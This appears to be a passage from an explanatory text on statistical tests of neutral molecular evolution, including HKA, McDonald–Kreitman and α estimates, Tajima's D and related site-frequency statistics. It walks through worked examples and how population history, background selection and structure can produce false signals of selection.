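Kreitman and Aguade (1986), in *Excess Polymorphism at the Adh Locus in Drosophila melanogaster*, found an exception in fruit flies. *Adh* is the gene for alcohol dehydrogenase, an enzyme that breaks down alcohol. The DNA just upstream of *Adh* was about twice as divergent as the gene between *D. melanogaster* and its relative *D. simulans*. But two *D. melanogaster* copies differed at about 0.7% of sites in the upstream DNA and 1% in the gene. A cruder survey of 81 fly lines gave a similar result. Kreitman and Aguade compared two regions because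 polymorphism and divergence in a single region give no expectation to test against.

Their statistics treated every site as independent, but neighbouring sites tend to share their ancestry, which makes the counts more variable. A year later, Hudson, Kreitman and Aguadé published a more conservative test, now known as HKA, in *A Test of Neutral Molecular Evolution Based on Nucleotide Data* (1987). The user first estimates the mutation rates, population size and split time that best explain all the counts together. The next step is to square the gap between each observed and expected count, divide the square by the variance expected under neutrality, and add up the results. If the total is too large, the user rejects the null. Hudson and colleagues rejected it for *Adh* and the DNA upstream.

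The rejection could mean too much polymorphism in the gene or too little beside it. Kreitman and Aguade favoured an excess in the gene, which balancing selection could produce by keeping two variants in the population longer than drift would. *D. melanogaster* has a "fast" and a "slow" version of the enzyme, and according to a classic hypothesis, different temperatures favoured different versions. Siddiq and Thornton (2019) tested and rejected this hypothesis in *Fitness effects but no temperature-mediated balancing selection at the polymorphic Adh gene*. *Ethanol resistance in Drosophila melanogaster has increased in parallel cold‐adapted populations* reports that they found that the fast version improves survival at all temperatures, and that genomic data show no signature of balancing selection at *Adh*. The HKA result was compatible with balancing selection but couldn't identify it as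 the cause.

Two regions may also differ in their ancestry or mutation rate in ways that the HKA model doesn't capture. The McDonald–Kreitman test largely avoids this problem because it compares synonymous and nonsynonymous sites that lie side by side in the same gene.

### The *Adh* counts

McDonald and Kreitman (1991), in *Adaptive protein evolution at the Adh locus in Drosophila*, applied their test to the same gene in three fruit fly species. They used 30 sequences, according to *Inferring the distribution of selective effects from a time inhomogeneous model*. A textbook table from Macmillan reproduces their counts:

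| | Fixed differences | Polymorphisms |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsynonymous | 7 | 2 |
| Synonymous | 17 | 42 |
| Nonsynonymous ÷ synonymous | 0.41 | 0.048 |

If synonymous and nonsynonymous changes were equally likely to be fixed, at least seven of the nine nonsynonymous changes would be among the 24 fixed differences about 0.7% of the time, so we can reject the null at the 0.05 threshold. McDonald and Kreitman suggested that positive selection had fixed the excess nonsynonymous changes.

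The neutrality index (NI) expresses the mismatch as a single number:

NI = (Pn/Ps) / (Dn/Ds) = 0.048/0.41 ≈ 0.12

The neutrality index equals 1 under the null. A value below 1 means an excess of nonsynonymous fixed differences, and a value above 1 means an excess of nonsynonymous polymorphisms.

The other common summary is α, an estimate of the proportion of nonsynonymous substitutions that positive selection fixed. If two nonsynonymous polymorphisms accompany 42 synonymous ones, then 17 synonymous substitutions should accompany 17 × 2/42 = 0.81 nonsynonymous ones. McDonald and Kreitman counted seven, so about 6.2 of the seven are in excess:

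α = 1 − (Ds × Pn)/(Dn × Ps) = 1 − (17 × 2)/(7 × 42) ≈ 0.88

α equals 1 − NI. It is a proportion of substitutions, so an α of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88% of amino-acid mutations were beneficial. The estimate depends heavily on the two polymorphisms. With five, α would be 0.71. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.39 to 0.98. Al-Saffar and Hahn (2022), in *Evaluating methods for estimating the proportion of adaptive amino acid substitutions*, say that α is more useful as an average across many genes.

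*D. melanogaster* lives in rotting fruit and tolerates more alcohol than its relatives, so biologists proposed that changes to the enzyme encoded by *Adh* had helped it adapt. *Experimental test and refutation of a classic case of molecular adaptation* (Siddiq, Loehlin and colleagues, 2017) tested this hypothesis. Courthouse News reports that the team inferred the gene's sequence from just before and just after the species evolved its tolerance, two to four million years ago, and made both versions of the enzyme. The changes had no detectable effect on how well the enzyme broke down alcohol. The team also engineered living flies with the ancestral genes, and concluded that the adaptive hypothesis was wrong. Kreitman advised them on the project, according to UChicago News' *Scientists engineer fruit flies with ancient genes to test causes of evolution*.

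The experiment refutes the explanation that had made an adaptive reading of the counts so persuasive. It doesn't change the counts or invalidate the original p-value. The excess could still reflect chance, selection for something other than alcohol tolerance, effects too small for a laboratory to detect, or changes in the lineages leading to the other species.

### Slightly harmful variants lower α

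The derivation above treated each nonsynonymous mutation as either neutral or quickly removed by selection. Many real mutations are slightly harmful, and these increase Pn much more than Dn.

Take a mutation with 4Ns = −4. By the formula in the first section, its chance of fixation is about 7.5% of the neutral chance. While it is rare, though, selection barely affects its frequency. Standard population-genetic theory gives the number of such variants at each frequency, relative to neutral variants with the same mutation rate:

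| Frequency of the new variant | Slightly harmful variants, relative to neutral ones |
|---|---|
| 1% | 97% |
| 10% | 74% |
| 50% | 24% |
| 90% | 9% |
| Approaching 100% | 7.5% |

Suppose that a set of genes has 100 synonymous polymorphisms and 100 synonymous substitutions. Neutral mutations contribute 20 nonsynonymous polymorphisms (Pn) and 20 nonsynonymous substitutions (Dn), and positive selection adds another 20 to Dn. The test correctly estimates α as 1 − 20/40 = 0.5.

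The next version of the example adds a group of slightly harmful mutations that would contribute 40 polymorphisms and 40 substitutions if they were neutral. With 4Ns = −4, they contribute about 27 polymorphisms in a sample of 100 sequences, but only three substitutions. Pn is now 47 and Dn is 43. The true α is 20/43, or 0.47, but the estimate is 1 − 47/43, or −0.09. A proportion can't be negative, so a negative estimate means that the model is wrong or the counts are too small to estimate α well.

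This bias is large in practice. When Al-Saffar and Hahn applied the uncorrected formula to genome-wide data from fruit flies, humans and the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*, α was negative in all three. A biologist who took these estimates at face value might conclude that positive selection had contributed nothing.

### Changes in population size can raise α

Polymorphisms reflect fairly recent selection, whereas most substitutions between species are older. The test assumes that purifying selection was equally effective in both periods. But selection removes slightly harmful mutations less effectively from small populations, as Ohta pointed out.

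Suppose a species had 1,000 members for most of the time since it split from its relative, then grew to 100,000 and stayed there long enough for its polymorphisms to reflect the new size. In the small population, the mutations with s = −0.0005 from the first section fix at almost a third of the neutral rate. If 40 of them would have fixed had they been neutral, about 13 did. In the large population, selection keeps nearly all such mutations at very low frequencies, where they are easy to exclude from the polymorphism count. With the same neutral counts as before and no beneficial mutations, Dn is 33 and Pn is 20. The estimate of α is therefore 0.39, although the true value is zero.

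The high values of α in early estimates from fruit flies might reflect population history instead of adaptation. Welch (2006), in *Estimating the Genomewide Rate of Adaptive Protein Evolution in Drosophila*, considered this the most serious of the test's biases. One possible check is whether α varies between genes, since a change in population size affects the whole genome. But genes also differ in how many slightly harmful mutations they can acquire, so population growth could also make α vary between them.

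Just after a population grows, it may have an excess of slightly harmful polymorphisms that selection hasn't yet removed, which would lower α. Al-Saffar and Hahn note that fruit flies, humans and *Arabidopsis* all expanded within the past tens of thousands of years, so they consider their estimates accurate or slightly too low. Their argument covers these recent expansions but doesn't rule out small populations much further back.

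Constraint on a gene can also change while population size stays the same, for instance if the gene's protein becomes less important. Chen and colleagues argue that such changes are common and that researchers often mistake them for positive selection. They compared the McDonald–Kreitman test with the codon-model tests in PAML, which use data from many species instead of polymorphism. If both methods detect adaptation, they should often identify the same genes. Of 5,425 fruit fly genes, the McDonald–Kreitman test indicated positive selection in 186 and PAML in 145. Only nine genes were in both sets, and about five would be expected by chance.

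Low power could explain this, because most genes have few changes to count. The McDonald–Kreitman test flagged only 3.4% of the genes at the 0.05 threshold, less than the allowed false-positive rate of 5%. To increase power, Chen and colleagues merged neighbouring genes into 200 groups of 20 to 30. The McDonald–Kreitman test then flagged 112 groups and PAML flagged 36. They had 20 groups in common, almost exactly the number expected by chance.

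The disagreement is troubling, but the tests are somewhat related. When Chen and colleagues relaxed the threshold for individual genes to 0.224, the two tests agreed on 91 fruit fly genes, compared with about 54 expected by chance. PAML's site model tests for codons that evolved quickly across the whole family tree, whereas the McDonald–Kreitman test concerns a single branch. But Chen and colleagues obtained similar results with a model restricted to that branch, and in their simulations they found no form of positive selection that only one test could detect. Their results give good reason to be cautious about a list of adaptive genes from either test, but less reason to doubt that adaptation occurred somewhere in the genome.

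### Frequency cut-offs and the asymptotic test

Since slightly harmful variants are mostly rare, the simplest correction is to ignore rare polymorphisms of both kinds. Justin Fay, Gerald Wyckoff and Chung-I Wu proposed this in 2001, and Al-Saffar and Hahn use a frequency cut-off of 15%. In the worked example with 4Ns = −4, that cut-off raises the estimate from −0.09 to about 0.22, still less than half the true value of 0.47. A higher cut-off would reduce the bias further but leave fewer polymorphisms to count.

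Messer and Petrov (2013), in *Frequent adaptation and the McDonald–Kreitman test*, showed that frequency cut-offs can work poorly. They simulated a population of 10,000 individuals with a chromosome of 10 million nucleotides, so they knew which substitutions were adaptive. In one case, the true α was about 0.4, but ignoring variants below 10% frequency gave an estimate of −0.2, and ignoring those below 50% gave only 0.18. This is partly because neighbouring mutations tend to be inherited together. A slightly harmful mutation can rise to a high frequency alongside a beneficial one, separate from it through recombination, and then decline slowly. While it declines, it is much less likely to reach fixation than its frequency suggests.

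Messer and Petrov's alternative uses variants at every frequency to work out what the bias would be at fixation. For each frequency x, they calculate

α(x) = 1 − (Ds/Dn) × Pn(x)/Ps(x)

where Pn(x) and Ps(x) count only the polymorphisms at that frequency. In the worked example, α(x) starts far too low and climbs as x increases, because the harmful variants become scarcer. As x approaches 1, their abundance relative to neutral variants approaches 7.5%, which is also their relative chance of fixation. The bias then disappears and α(x) approaches 0.47.

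Real samples contain few variants at very high frequencies, so Messer and Petrov fit a curve to the rest,

α(x) ≈ a + b × e^(−cx)

and extend it to x = 1. This is the asymptotic McDonald–Kreitman test, for which Haller and Messer (2017), in *asymptoticMK*, provide a web tool. In a simulation with a true α of 0.42, a 10% cut-off gave 0.08 and the asymptotic test gave 0.38. Anything that distorts the frequencies of synonymous and nonsynonymous variants equally, such as population growth, cancels out of Pn(x)/Ps(x).

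The extrapolation still assumes that purifying selection has been stable, so the asymptotic test doesn't remove the upward bias from small ancestral populations. It also assumes that beneficial mutations contribute little to polymorphism. If many of them are on their way to fixation, they increase Pn(x) at high frequencies, where the extrapolation is most sensitive, and the estimate of α is too low. Al-Saffar and Hahn found that the asymptotic test underestimated α in 14 of 15 simulated datasets. They suggest that the cause might be slightly harmful or slightly beneficial polymorphisms, or harmful mutations at neighbouring sites.

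### Fitting a distribution of fitness effects

A more elaborate repair is to estimate how harmful the mutations are. The distribution of fitness effects describes what proportion of new mutations have each value of s. Researchers estimate it from the site-frequency spectrum, which is the count of polymorphic sites at which the new variant appears in one, two, three and so on of the sampled sequences. They proceed in three steps:

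1. They fit a model of population history to the spectrum of synonymous variants, which they treat as neutral.
2. Holding that history fixed, they find the distribution of fitness effects that best explains the spectrum of nonsynonymous variants. Most methods assume that harmful effects follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves with two parameters.
3. They calculate how many nonsynonymous substitutions this distribution would produce without positive selection, and attribute any excess to adaptation.

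Messer and Petrov tested one popular program of this kind, DFE-alpha, on simulated populations of constant size. When they correctly set the program to assume constant size, it overestimated α, giving 0.12 when the true value was zero and 0.68 when the true value was 0.47. When they let it fit a change in population size, the estimates improved to 0.00 and 0.53, but the program also wrongly inferred that the population had grown five- to tenfold.

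Selection at neighbouring sites explains this odd result. It had skewed the synonymous variants towards low frequencies, much as population growth would, and had skewed the nonsynonymous variants in about the same way. Fitting growth that had not happened therefore corrected both frequency spectra and left α roughly accurate. But the model's estimates of population history and of the average strength of purifying selection were wrong, so an accurate α is not evidence that the rest of the fitted model is true.

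Al-Saffar and Hahn compared nine methods on their 15 simulated datasets, in which the true α ranged from 0.01 to 0.95. The uncorrected formula and the 15% cut-off always underestimated α. The most accurate methods modelled both harmful and beneficial mutations, and one of them, which used a gamma distribution for each, was always within 0.15 of the true value. Two other methods that model fitness effects tended to overestimate α. The simulations somewhat favoured the most accurate methods, because harmful effects actually followed a gamma distribution and the population size stayed constant.

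### Estimates for fruit flies and humans

With these corrections, most recent estimates put α near 0.5 in *D. melanogaster* and near 0.1 in humans:

| Method | *D. melanogaster* | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Variants at 10% to 90% frequency only (Messer and Petrov) | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| Asymptotic test (Messer and Petrov) | 0.57 (0.54 to 0.60) | 0.13 (0.09 to 0.19) |
| Range of five fitness-effect methods (Al-Saffar and Hahn) | 0.42 to 0.74 | −0.08 to 0.39 |
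| Average of the three most accurate in simulations (Al-Saffar and Hahn) | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The brackets for the asymptotic test show only how much the estimate varies when the data are resampled. Uncertainty about the choice of model is much larger. Given the same human data, the five fitness-effect methods disagree even about whether α is positive. The two highest human estimates came from methods that also tended to overestimate α in simulations, which is a reason to prefer the lower values. Al-Saffar and Hahn also cite a 2019 estimate of 0.135 for humans, from a method that models the effects of harmful mutations at neighbouring sites.

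Both human estimates concern changes since the split from chimpanzees. As *Viruses are a dominant driver of protein adaptation in mammals* describes, these changes are usually isolated by counting sites where chimpanzees and orangutans share a nucleotide and all sampled humans have a different one. Al-Saffar and Hahn used polymorphisms from 661 people in African populations and 16,947 genes. For flies, they used 110 genomes from sub-Saharan Africa and 10,318 genes, with *D. simulans* as the comparison species.

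Earlier estimates for fruit flies were sometimes much higher. *Similar rates of protein adaptation in Drosophila miranda and D. melanogaster* cites values of about 50% and up to 95%, and attributes the differences partly to researchers' choice of genes, chromosomes and populations. The choice of chromosome seems to matter. Al-Saffar and Hahn used eight methods, and seven gave a higher α for the X chromosome than for the other chromosomes.

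Population size probably explains at least part of the gap between flies and humans. A mutation with an advantage of s = 0.0001 is about four times as likely to fix as a neutral one in a population of 10,000, a common estimate of the human effective size, but 400 times as likely in a population of a million. Small populations also fix slightly harmful mutations more often, which increases the total number of substitutions and so reduces the proportion that are adaptive. A low α in humans could therefore mean few adaptive changes, many slightly harmful ones, or both. But population size may not explain every difference between species. *D. miranda* and *D. melanogaster* have similar rates of protein adaptation despite different current effective sizes, though those sizes may have been different when most of the substitutions occurred.

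## Site-frequency statistics: Tajima's D and its relatives

The McDonald–Kreitman test relies on differences between species, which may have taken millions of years to accumulate. The frequencies of polymorphisms can reveal more recent selection, and a biologist can measure them in a single population. She sequences the same stretch of DNA from several members and compares its site-frequency spectrum with the one that mutation and drift would produce. (The spectrum of a neural network's weight matrix is something else, a list of numbers calculated from the matrix.)

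### The standard neutral model

The usual null hypothesis is the standard neutral model, which assumes constant population size, random mating and no selection. The calculations also assume that no site mutates twice. In a sample of n sequences, the expected number of sites at which exactly i of them carry the new variant is then

θ/i, where θ = 4Nμ

Here N is the number of individuals and μ is the mutation rate per generation for the whole stretch of DNA. Korneliussen, Moltke and colleagues (2013), in *Calculation of Tajima's D and other neutrality test statistics*, simulated human data with N = 10,000 and 2.35 mutations per 100 million nucleotides per generation. These values give θ = 4.7 for a stretch of 5,000 nucleotides.

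A sample of three copies shows where θ/i comes from. Any two copies have a 1/(2N) probability of descending from the same parent copy in the previous generation, so two lineages take 2N generations on average to merge. Three copies form three pairs, so the first merger takes only 2N/3 generations on average, and the remaining two lineages take another 2N. A mutation that arose while there were three lineages ends up in one sampled copy. While there were two, one lineage led to one sampled copy and the other led to two. The branches leading to one copy have an expected total length of 3 × 2N/3 + 2N = 4N generations, and the branch leading to two has an expected length of 2N. Multiplying by μ gives an expected θ sites with one copy of the new variant and θ/2 sites with two. The University of Helsinki's *Properties of coalescence* gives the same rule for larger samples, in which the branches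 with i descendants have a total length proportional to 1/i.

Rare variants are common even without selection. In a sample of ten sequences, 35% of polymorphic sites should be singletons, where only one sequence has the new variant, and only 4% should be sites where nine sequences have it. A biologist can't conclude that selection is keeping variants rare unless she finds a larger share of rare variants than expected without selection.

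### Two estimates of θ

Tajima (1989), in *Statistical Method for Testing the Neutral Mutation Hypothesis by DNA Polymorphism*, compared two ways of estimating θ from the same sequences. The first uses S, the number of polymorphic sites. Adding up the expected spectrum gives θ × a, where

a = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1)

so S/a is an estimate of θ. G. A. Watterson had introduced this estimate in 1975.

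The second is π, the average number of differences between two sequences in the sample. Two lineages take 2N generations on average to reach their common ancestor, so mutations can accumulate over a total of 4N generations along the two lineages. The expected number of differences is 4Nμ, which is θ. Both estimates therefore have the same average under the null, although they rarely agree exactly in one sample.

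Every polymorphic site adds the same amount to S/a, but the amount it adds to π depends on the variant's frequency. A variant carried by i of n sequences creates a difference in i(n − i) of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so variants at intermediate frequencies add the most to π.

Suppose ten sequences have 14 polymorphic sites. For n = 10, a is 2.83, so the first estimate of θ is 14/2.83 = 4.95. If all 14 variants are singletons, each site differs in 9 of the 45 pairs, and π is 14 × 9/45 = 2.8. If each variant is in five of the ten sequences, each site differs in 25 pairs, and π is 7.8.

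Tajima's D is the gap between the estimates divided by its standard deviation under the null:

D = (π − S/a) / SD

Tajima's formula for the standard deviation gives 1.08 here, so D is −1.99 for the singletons and 2.62 for the variants at frequency one half. An excess of rare variants makes D negative, and an excess of variants at intermediate frequencies makes it positive.

### Selective sweeps and balancing selection

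A selective sweep can make Tajima's D negative. A beneficial mutation arises on one copy of a chromosome and spreads, carrying the nearby variants on that copy with it, which geneticists call hitchhiking. If recombination doesn't separate them, every member of the population ends up with the same version of the surrounding DNA. Later mutations arise on separate copies, so for a time most polymorphisms are singletons. The genealogy of a sample looks like a star, with its branches all starting from about the same point.

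This pattern is temporary. In a population of 10,000 with θ = 4.95, if a sweep removed all variation 1,000 generations ago, a sample of ten sequences would have an average of at most 1.2 polymorphic sites, too few to test. Much later, drift restores the usual spectrum. Simonsen, Churchill and Aquadro (1995), in *Properties of statistical tests of neutrality for DNA polymorphism data*, found by simulation that Tajima's D can detect a sweep only if it happened within a certain interval in the recent past. A D near zero is therefore weak evidence against older or very recent sweeps.

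Balancing selection can make D positive. If selection keeps two versions of a gene in the population for a very long time, the DNA around each version accumulates its own mutations. If each version makes up half of the population's copies, a mutation found on every copy of one version and no copy of the other has a frequency of one half. According to *A Model-Based Approach for Identifying Signatures of Ancient Balancing Selection*, the number of polymorphisms at linked neutral sites also rises. Korneliussen and colleagues list the ABO blood group and the HLA immune genes among the cases of selection that researchers have found with frequency-based tests.

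But D also depends on how common the two versions are. If the rarer one is in two of ten sequences, each variant that distinguishes the two versions differs in 16 of the 45 pairs of sequences, or 35.6%, close to the neutral average of 35.3%. Fourteen such variants would give a D of 0.03, even though the spectrum would be very different from the neutral one. The HKA test might still detect the selection, because it checks for an unusual number of polymorphisms.

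Neither pattern identifies the target of selection. Kreitman, in *Methods to detect selection in populations with applications to the human*, points out that selection may have acted on the sites under study or on a site close to them. In a sweep, for example, the variants a biologist counts may all be neutral, and the beneficial mutation may lie in a neighbouring gene.

### Weighting the spectrum differently

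Under the neutral null, the expected number of sites at count i is θ/i, so multiplying the observed number by i gives an estimate of θ. Ten sequences provide nine such estimates, one for each count from 1 to 9. *A General Framework for Neutrality Tests Based on the Site Frequency Spectrum* (Ramos-Onsins, Marmorini and colleagues, 2023) describes most tests of this kind as comparisons between two weighted averages of these estimates. Both averages should equal θ under the null, and researchers can choose weights that make the averages differ under the kind of selection they want to detect.

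*Statistical Tests of Neutrality of Mutations* (Fu and Li, 1993) divides mutations into external ones, on branches that lead to a single sampled copy, and internal ones, on all other branches. The expected number of external mutations is θ, whatever the sample size. One of the paper's statistics, also named D, compares the observed number of external mutations with an estimate of θ from the internal ones, and another, F, compares it with π. Many external mutations are recent, so an excess of them may include slightly harmful variants that selection hasn't yet removed.

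To identify external mutations, biologists need to know which variant at each site is new. They usually infer this from an outgroup, a related species that presumably still has the ancestral nucleotide. Fu and Li also provided D* and F*, which need no outgroup and count every site where one sequence differs from all the others. Simonsen and colleagues found that Tajima's D was generally more powerful than D* and F* at detecting a selective sweep, so giving extra weight to singletons doesn't necessarily help.

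Tajima's D needs no outgroup, but it treats a variant found in one of ten sequences the same as one found in nine, because each creates a difference in nine pairs of sequences. Fay and Wu (2000), in *Hitchhiking under positive Darwinian selection*, proposed that distinguishing the two could help identify sweeps. During a sweep, recombination occasionally moves the beneficial mutation onto a chromosome with different neighbouring variants, so some surviving copies of the nearby DNA don't descend from the copy on which the mutation arose. Suppose nine of ten sampled copies descend from that original copy and one doesn't. Older variants that were on the original may now be in nine sequences, although they were rare before the sweep.

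Fay and Wu's statistic, H, is π minus a third estimate of θ, θ_H, that gives the most weight to common new variants. A variant in i sequences adds 2i²/(n(n − 1)) to θ_H, so with ten sequences a singleton adds 0.02 and a variant in nine adds 1.8. Software often divides H by its standard deviation, but the values below are simple differences:

| Ten sequences, 14 polymorphic sites | New variant in one sequence | In five | In nine |
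|---|---|---|---|
| θ from the number of sites (S/a) | 4.95 | 4.95 | 4.95 |
| θ from pairwise differences (π) | 2.8 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| θ_H | 0.3 | 7.8 | 25.2 |
| Tajima's D | −1.99 | 2.62 | −1.99 |
| Fu and Li's internal estimate minus external estimate | −14 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Fay and Wu's H | 2.5 | 0 | −22.4 |

*Decomposing the site frequency spectrum* (Ferretti, Ledda and colleagues, 2015) explains these differences by the shape of the genealogy. A lopsided tree, in which the oldest split separates a few copies from the rest, lowers both Tajima's D and H. Long recent branches lower D but raise H. A star-shaped genealogy therefore gives a negative D without a negative H, so H is a poor test for a sweep that removed all the older variation.

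H can, however, reveal sweeps that D misses. CSHL Press' *Measuring Distortions in the Pattern of Neutral Variation* gives an example with six sequences and 11 polymorphic sites. The new variant appears in one sequence at five sites, in two sequences at one site, and in four sequences at the other five sites. S/a is 4.8 and π is 4.9, so Tajima's D is almost zero, but θ_H is 5.9. With so few sites, this difference could easily be due to chance. A real example is the DNA around the Duffy gene in West Africa, where selection fixed a variant that protects against malaria. Tajima's D is not negative there, but H is significant.

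Ramos-Onsins and colleagues show that no choice of weights lets a test of this form detect every departure from the neutral spectrum, and they recommend designing tests for a particular alternative. Even then, the weights may change with sample size. In one test for admixture, the mixing of previously separate populations, variants at frequencies of 0.3 to 0.4 have an average weight of 0.5 in a sample of ten but −0.75 in a sample of 100. The same excess of these variants could therefore push the statistic in opposite directions in the two samples.

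The weights also determine how much errors distort each statistic. A sequencing error in one copy usually looks like a new singleton. Five false singletons in the worked example would raise Fu and Li's external estimate by five but π by only one. For H, a more serious error is mistaking which variant is new, which can happen if the outgroup has mutated at the same site. Misreading one singleton as a new variant carried by nine of the ten sequences lowers H by 1.8.

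Stricter rules for accepting a variant remove false singletons, but they also remove real ones, which raises Tajima's D. Korneliussen and colleagues tried ten thresholds on simulated data in which each site had been read only a few times, and none gave unbiased values of D in all their scenarios. The bias also depended on whether selection had occurred. They recommend calculating the statistics from genotype probabilities instead of first assigning each individual a genotype.

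### Simulating the null

After calculating D, a biologist still needs to know how often neutral evolution would produce a value as extreme. Each polymorphic site has a 35% chance of being a singleton under the null, so if the sites were independent, the probability that all 14 are singletons would be less than one in a million. The true probability is higher because the sites share a genealogy, and if it happens to have long external branches, many of the mutations will be singletons together.

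Tajima approximated the distribution of D with a beta distribution, but researchers can now simulate it:

1. Generate a random genealogy for n sequences under the standard neutral model, merging pairs of lineages at the expected rates.
2. Place mutations at random along its branches.
3. Calculate the statistic from the resulting sequences.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and find the proportion of results at least as extreme as the observed one.

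The proportion in the last step is the p-value. A common rule of thumb treats values of D below −2 or above 2 as probably significant, but D cannot fall below −1.99 in a sample of ten sequences with 14 polymorphic sites. A test with a cut-off of −2 would therefore never detect an excess of rare variants in such a sample.

Simulation is particularly useful for H. In a neutral genealogy of ten copies, the oldest split separates one copy from the other nine 22% of the time. Any mutation on the branch leading to the nine will then look like a variant that a sweep carried to high frequency. A few such variants are weak evidence of selection, especially if they lie close together, because they then probably share a genealogy.

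In the second step, the biologist doesn't know θ, so she can either fix it at its estimated value and let the number of mutations vary, or place exactly as many mutations as she observed. For 30 sequences and a θ of 1, the first method gives 5% thresholds of −1.585 and 1.969. But about 7% of simulated neutral samples with exactly seven polymorphic sites fall outside those thresholds, and no samples with only one polymorphic site do. Simonsen and colleagues accounted for the uncertainty in θ by calculating thresholds over a range of plausible values.

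Recombination gives different parts of a sequence different genealogies. Averaging over them makes extreme values of the statistic less likely, so a test based on simulations without recombination is usually conservative.

The p-value depends on all of the simulation's assumptions, including constant population size. Fu (1997), in *Statistical tests of neutrality of mutations against population growth*, found that population growth and hitchhiking leave very similar patterns. *Demographic history of the Jomon people* uses Tajima's D on non-coding DNA to look for changes in population size rather than selection.

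## Population history, linked selection and the choice of null

Population growth and a selective sweep can produce the same negative Tajima's D, so rejecting the standard neutral model doesn't by itself show that selection acted on the tested sites. Drummond and Suchard (2008), in *Fully Bayesian tests of neutrality using genealogical summary statistics*, point out that most neutrality tests make assumptions about both mutation and population size, and that a violation of either can cause a rejection. Real populations violate the standard neutral model's assumptions to some extent, and how often this leads to a false positive depends on the test and the size of the violation.

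### Growth and bottlenecks

In a population that has grown rapidly, few lineages merge until we trace them back to when the population was small, and then they merge in quick succession. As after a sweep, the genealogy looks like a star and most variants are singletons. With extreme growth, D in a sample of ten sequences with 14 polymorphic sites would nearly always be close to −1.99, its minimum, and the false-positive rate would approach 100%.

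A bottleneck, a temporary collapse in population size, has less uniform effects. *Recommendations for improving statistical inference in population genomics* (Johri, Aquadro and colleagues, 2022) simulates one scenario in which a population of 5,000 shrinks to 50 for 100 generations. Any two lineages have a 63% chance of merging in that time. In some stretches of DNA, all the sampled lineages merge during the bottleneck, which produces a star-shaped genealogy. In others, two or more lineages survive the bottleneck, and the old variants that distinguish them stay at intermediate frequencies. A neutral bottleneck can therefore leave a few stretches that look swept among many that don't, much as selection on a few genes would.

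Crisci, Poh and colleagues (2013), in *The impact of equilibrium assumptions on tests of selection*, measured how often this produces false positives in several tests. They simulated stretches of 50,000 nucleotides in a population of 10,000 and sampled 40 sequences. One program, OmegaPlus, detects sweeps from the pattern of linkage disequilibrium, the association between variants at different sites. After a sweep, variants on the same side of the beneficial mutation tend to be strongly associated, but variants on opposite sides don't. At a threshold meant to allow 5% false positives, OmegaPlus reported a sweep in up to 91% of simulations with no selection. The worst case was a 99% reduction in population size that had ended about 1,000 generations earlier. When the population size was constant and a sweep had occurred, OmegaPlus detected it in at most 46% of simulations.

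Two programs that use the site-frequency spectrum, SweepFinder and SweeD, gave few false positives after bottlenecks, partly because they have low power. They detected fewer than 5% of cases in which sweeps recurred in a population of constant size, and only about a third of strong, single, recent sweeps.

Small details of how the null is simulated can change the false positive rate. SweepFinder initially had a false positive rate of nearly 30% in neutral populations of constant size. Crisci and colleagues traced this to a mismatch in sampling. One simulator drew two sequences from each of 20 individuals, while the simulator used to set the threshold drew 40 sequences, each from a different individual. Correcting the mismatch brought the rate below 5%.

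### Population structure

Many species consist of groups that rarely interbreed. Suppose two groups have been separate for so long that nearly every polymorphic site in a combined sample is a fixed difference between them. If a biologist sequences five members of each group, one copy from each, every new variant appears in half of the sample. With 14 polymorphic sites, Tajima's D is 2.62, as if balancing selection had kept two versions of the gene. If she samples nine members of one group and one of the other, each new variant appears in either one or nine sequences. D is then −1.99, and Fay and Wu's H is about −10, which looks like a sweep.

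In this extreme case, Tajima's D has a false-positive rate close to 100%, and the kind of selection it seems to indicate depends only on whom she sampled. Migration between the groups weakens the effect, but she may not know the groups exist.

If she does know, she can count each variant separately in the two populations. Mathew and Jensen (2015), in *Evaluating the ability of the pairwise joint site frequency spectrum*, tested this approach on simulated populations that had split but still exchanged migrants. They could infer that selection had occurred and estimate the population history accurately, but couldn't always estimate the strength of selection precisely.

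### Background selection

Background selection removes neutral variants that happen to lie near harmful mutations. Consider a stretch of DNA without recombination, in which each copy acquires a harmful mutation with probability u per generation, and each such mutation reduces its carriers' fitness by s. If selection is strong enough to overcome drift, the fraction of copies with no harmful mutations settles at about

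e^(−u/s)

The other copies will eventually disappear, so almost all future copies descend from this fraction. If u is 0.0007 and s is 0.001, the fraction is about half, and neutral variation falls to roughly what a population half the size would have.

Background selection could easily look like a sweep. Suppose a biologist sequences ten copies of a stretch of DNA, and has estimated from the rest of the genome that θ is 4.95 for a stretch of that length. Under the standard neutral model without recombination, she would find four or fewer polymorphic sites only 4.6% of the time, so she might treat that result as significant. If background selection has halved the effective population size, she would find four or fewer about 30% of the time. In that case selection has acted near these sites, but by removing harmful mutations rather than spreading a beneficial one.

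Background selection also increases the share of rare variants, which makes it hard to correct for population history first and look for selection afterwards. Johri, Riall and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Purifying and Background Selection*, tested two common programs for inferring population history and found that they could report growth that had not happened, even after functional regions had been masked.

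### Variation in mutation and recombination rates

The biologist in the first section expected ten substitutions and rejected neutrality if she counted four or fewer. If ten is the right expectation, she will reject neutrality 2.9% of the time when there is no selection. But suppose that mutation rates vary between stretches of DNA, following a gamma distribution with a standard deviation of half the mean. If she uses the mean rate for every stretch, she will reject neutrality in 17% of the stretches that are not under selection.

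Variation in recombination has a similar effect, because sites with little recombination between them share a genealogy. With θ at 4.95, a sample of ten sequences has 14 polymorphic sites on average. The probability of seeing seven or fewer is 3% if each site has its own genealogy, but 17% if there is no recombination. A null that assumes too much recombination therefore makes ordinary stretches look depleted of variation.

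Johri and colleagues let both rates vary by the same relative amount, with a standard deviation of half the mean, but drew them from a normal distribution. They found that ignoring the variation could inflate the inferred strength of sweeps. *Detecting recent selective sweeps while controlling for mutation rate and background selection* (Huber, DeGiorgio and colleagues, 2015) addressed two of these confounds within the sweep test.

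Less familiar violations of a null model's assumptions can also produce false signals of selection. In another neutral simulation by Johri and colleagues, the offspring of one individual replaced 5% or 10% of the population each generation, as can happen in species such as marine animals that release huge numbers of eggs. Inference with a model that left out this effect wrongly indicated frequent, strong sweeps, because many lineages merged at once, as they do during a sweep.

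### Building the null from processes that always act

Johri and colleagues then simulated fruit-fly-like DNA under several histories and fitted two wrong models to each. One had no selection but allowed the population size to change, and the other had recurrent sweeps in a population of constant size. Both models could fit the data well, so a researcher who tried only one could easily mistake its good fit for evidence that the model was correct.

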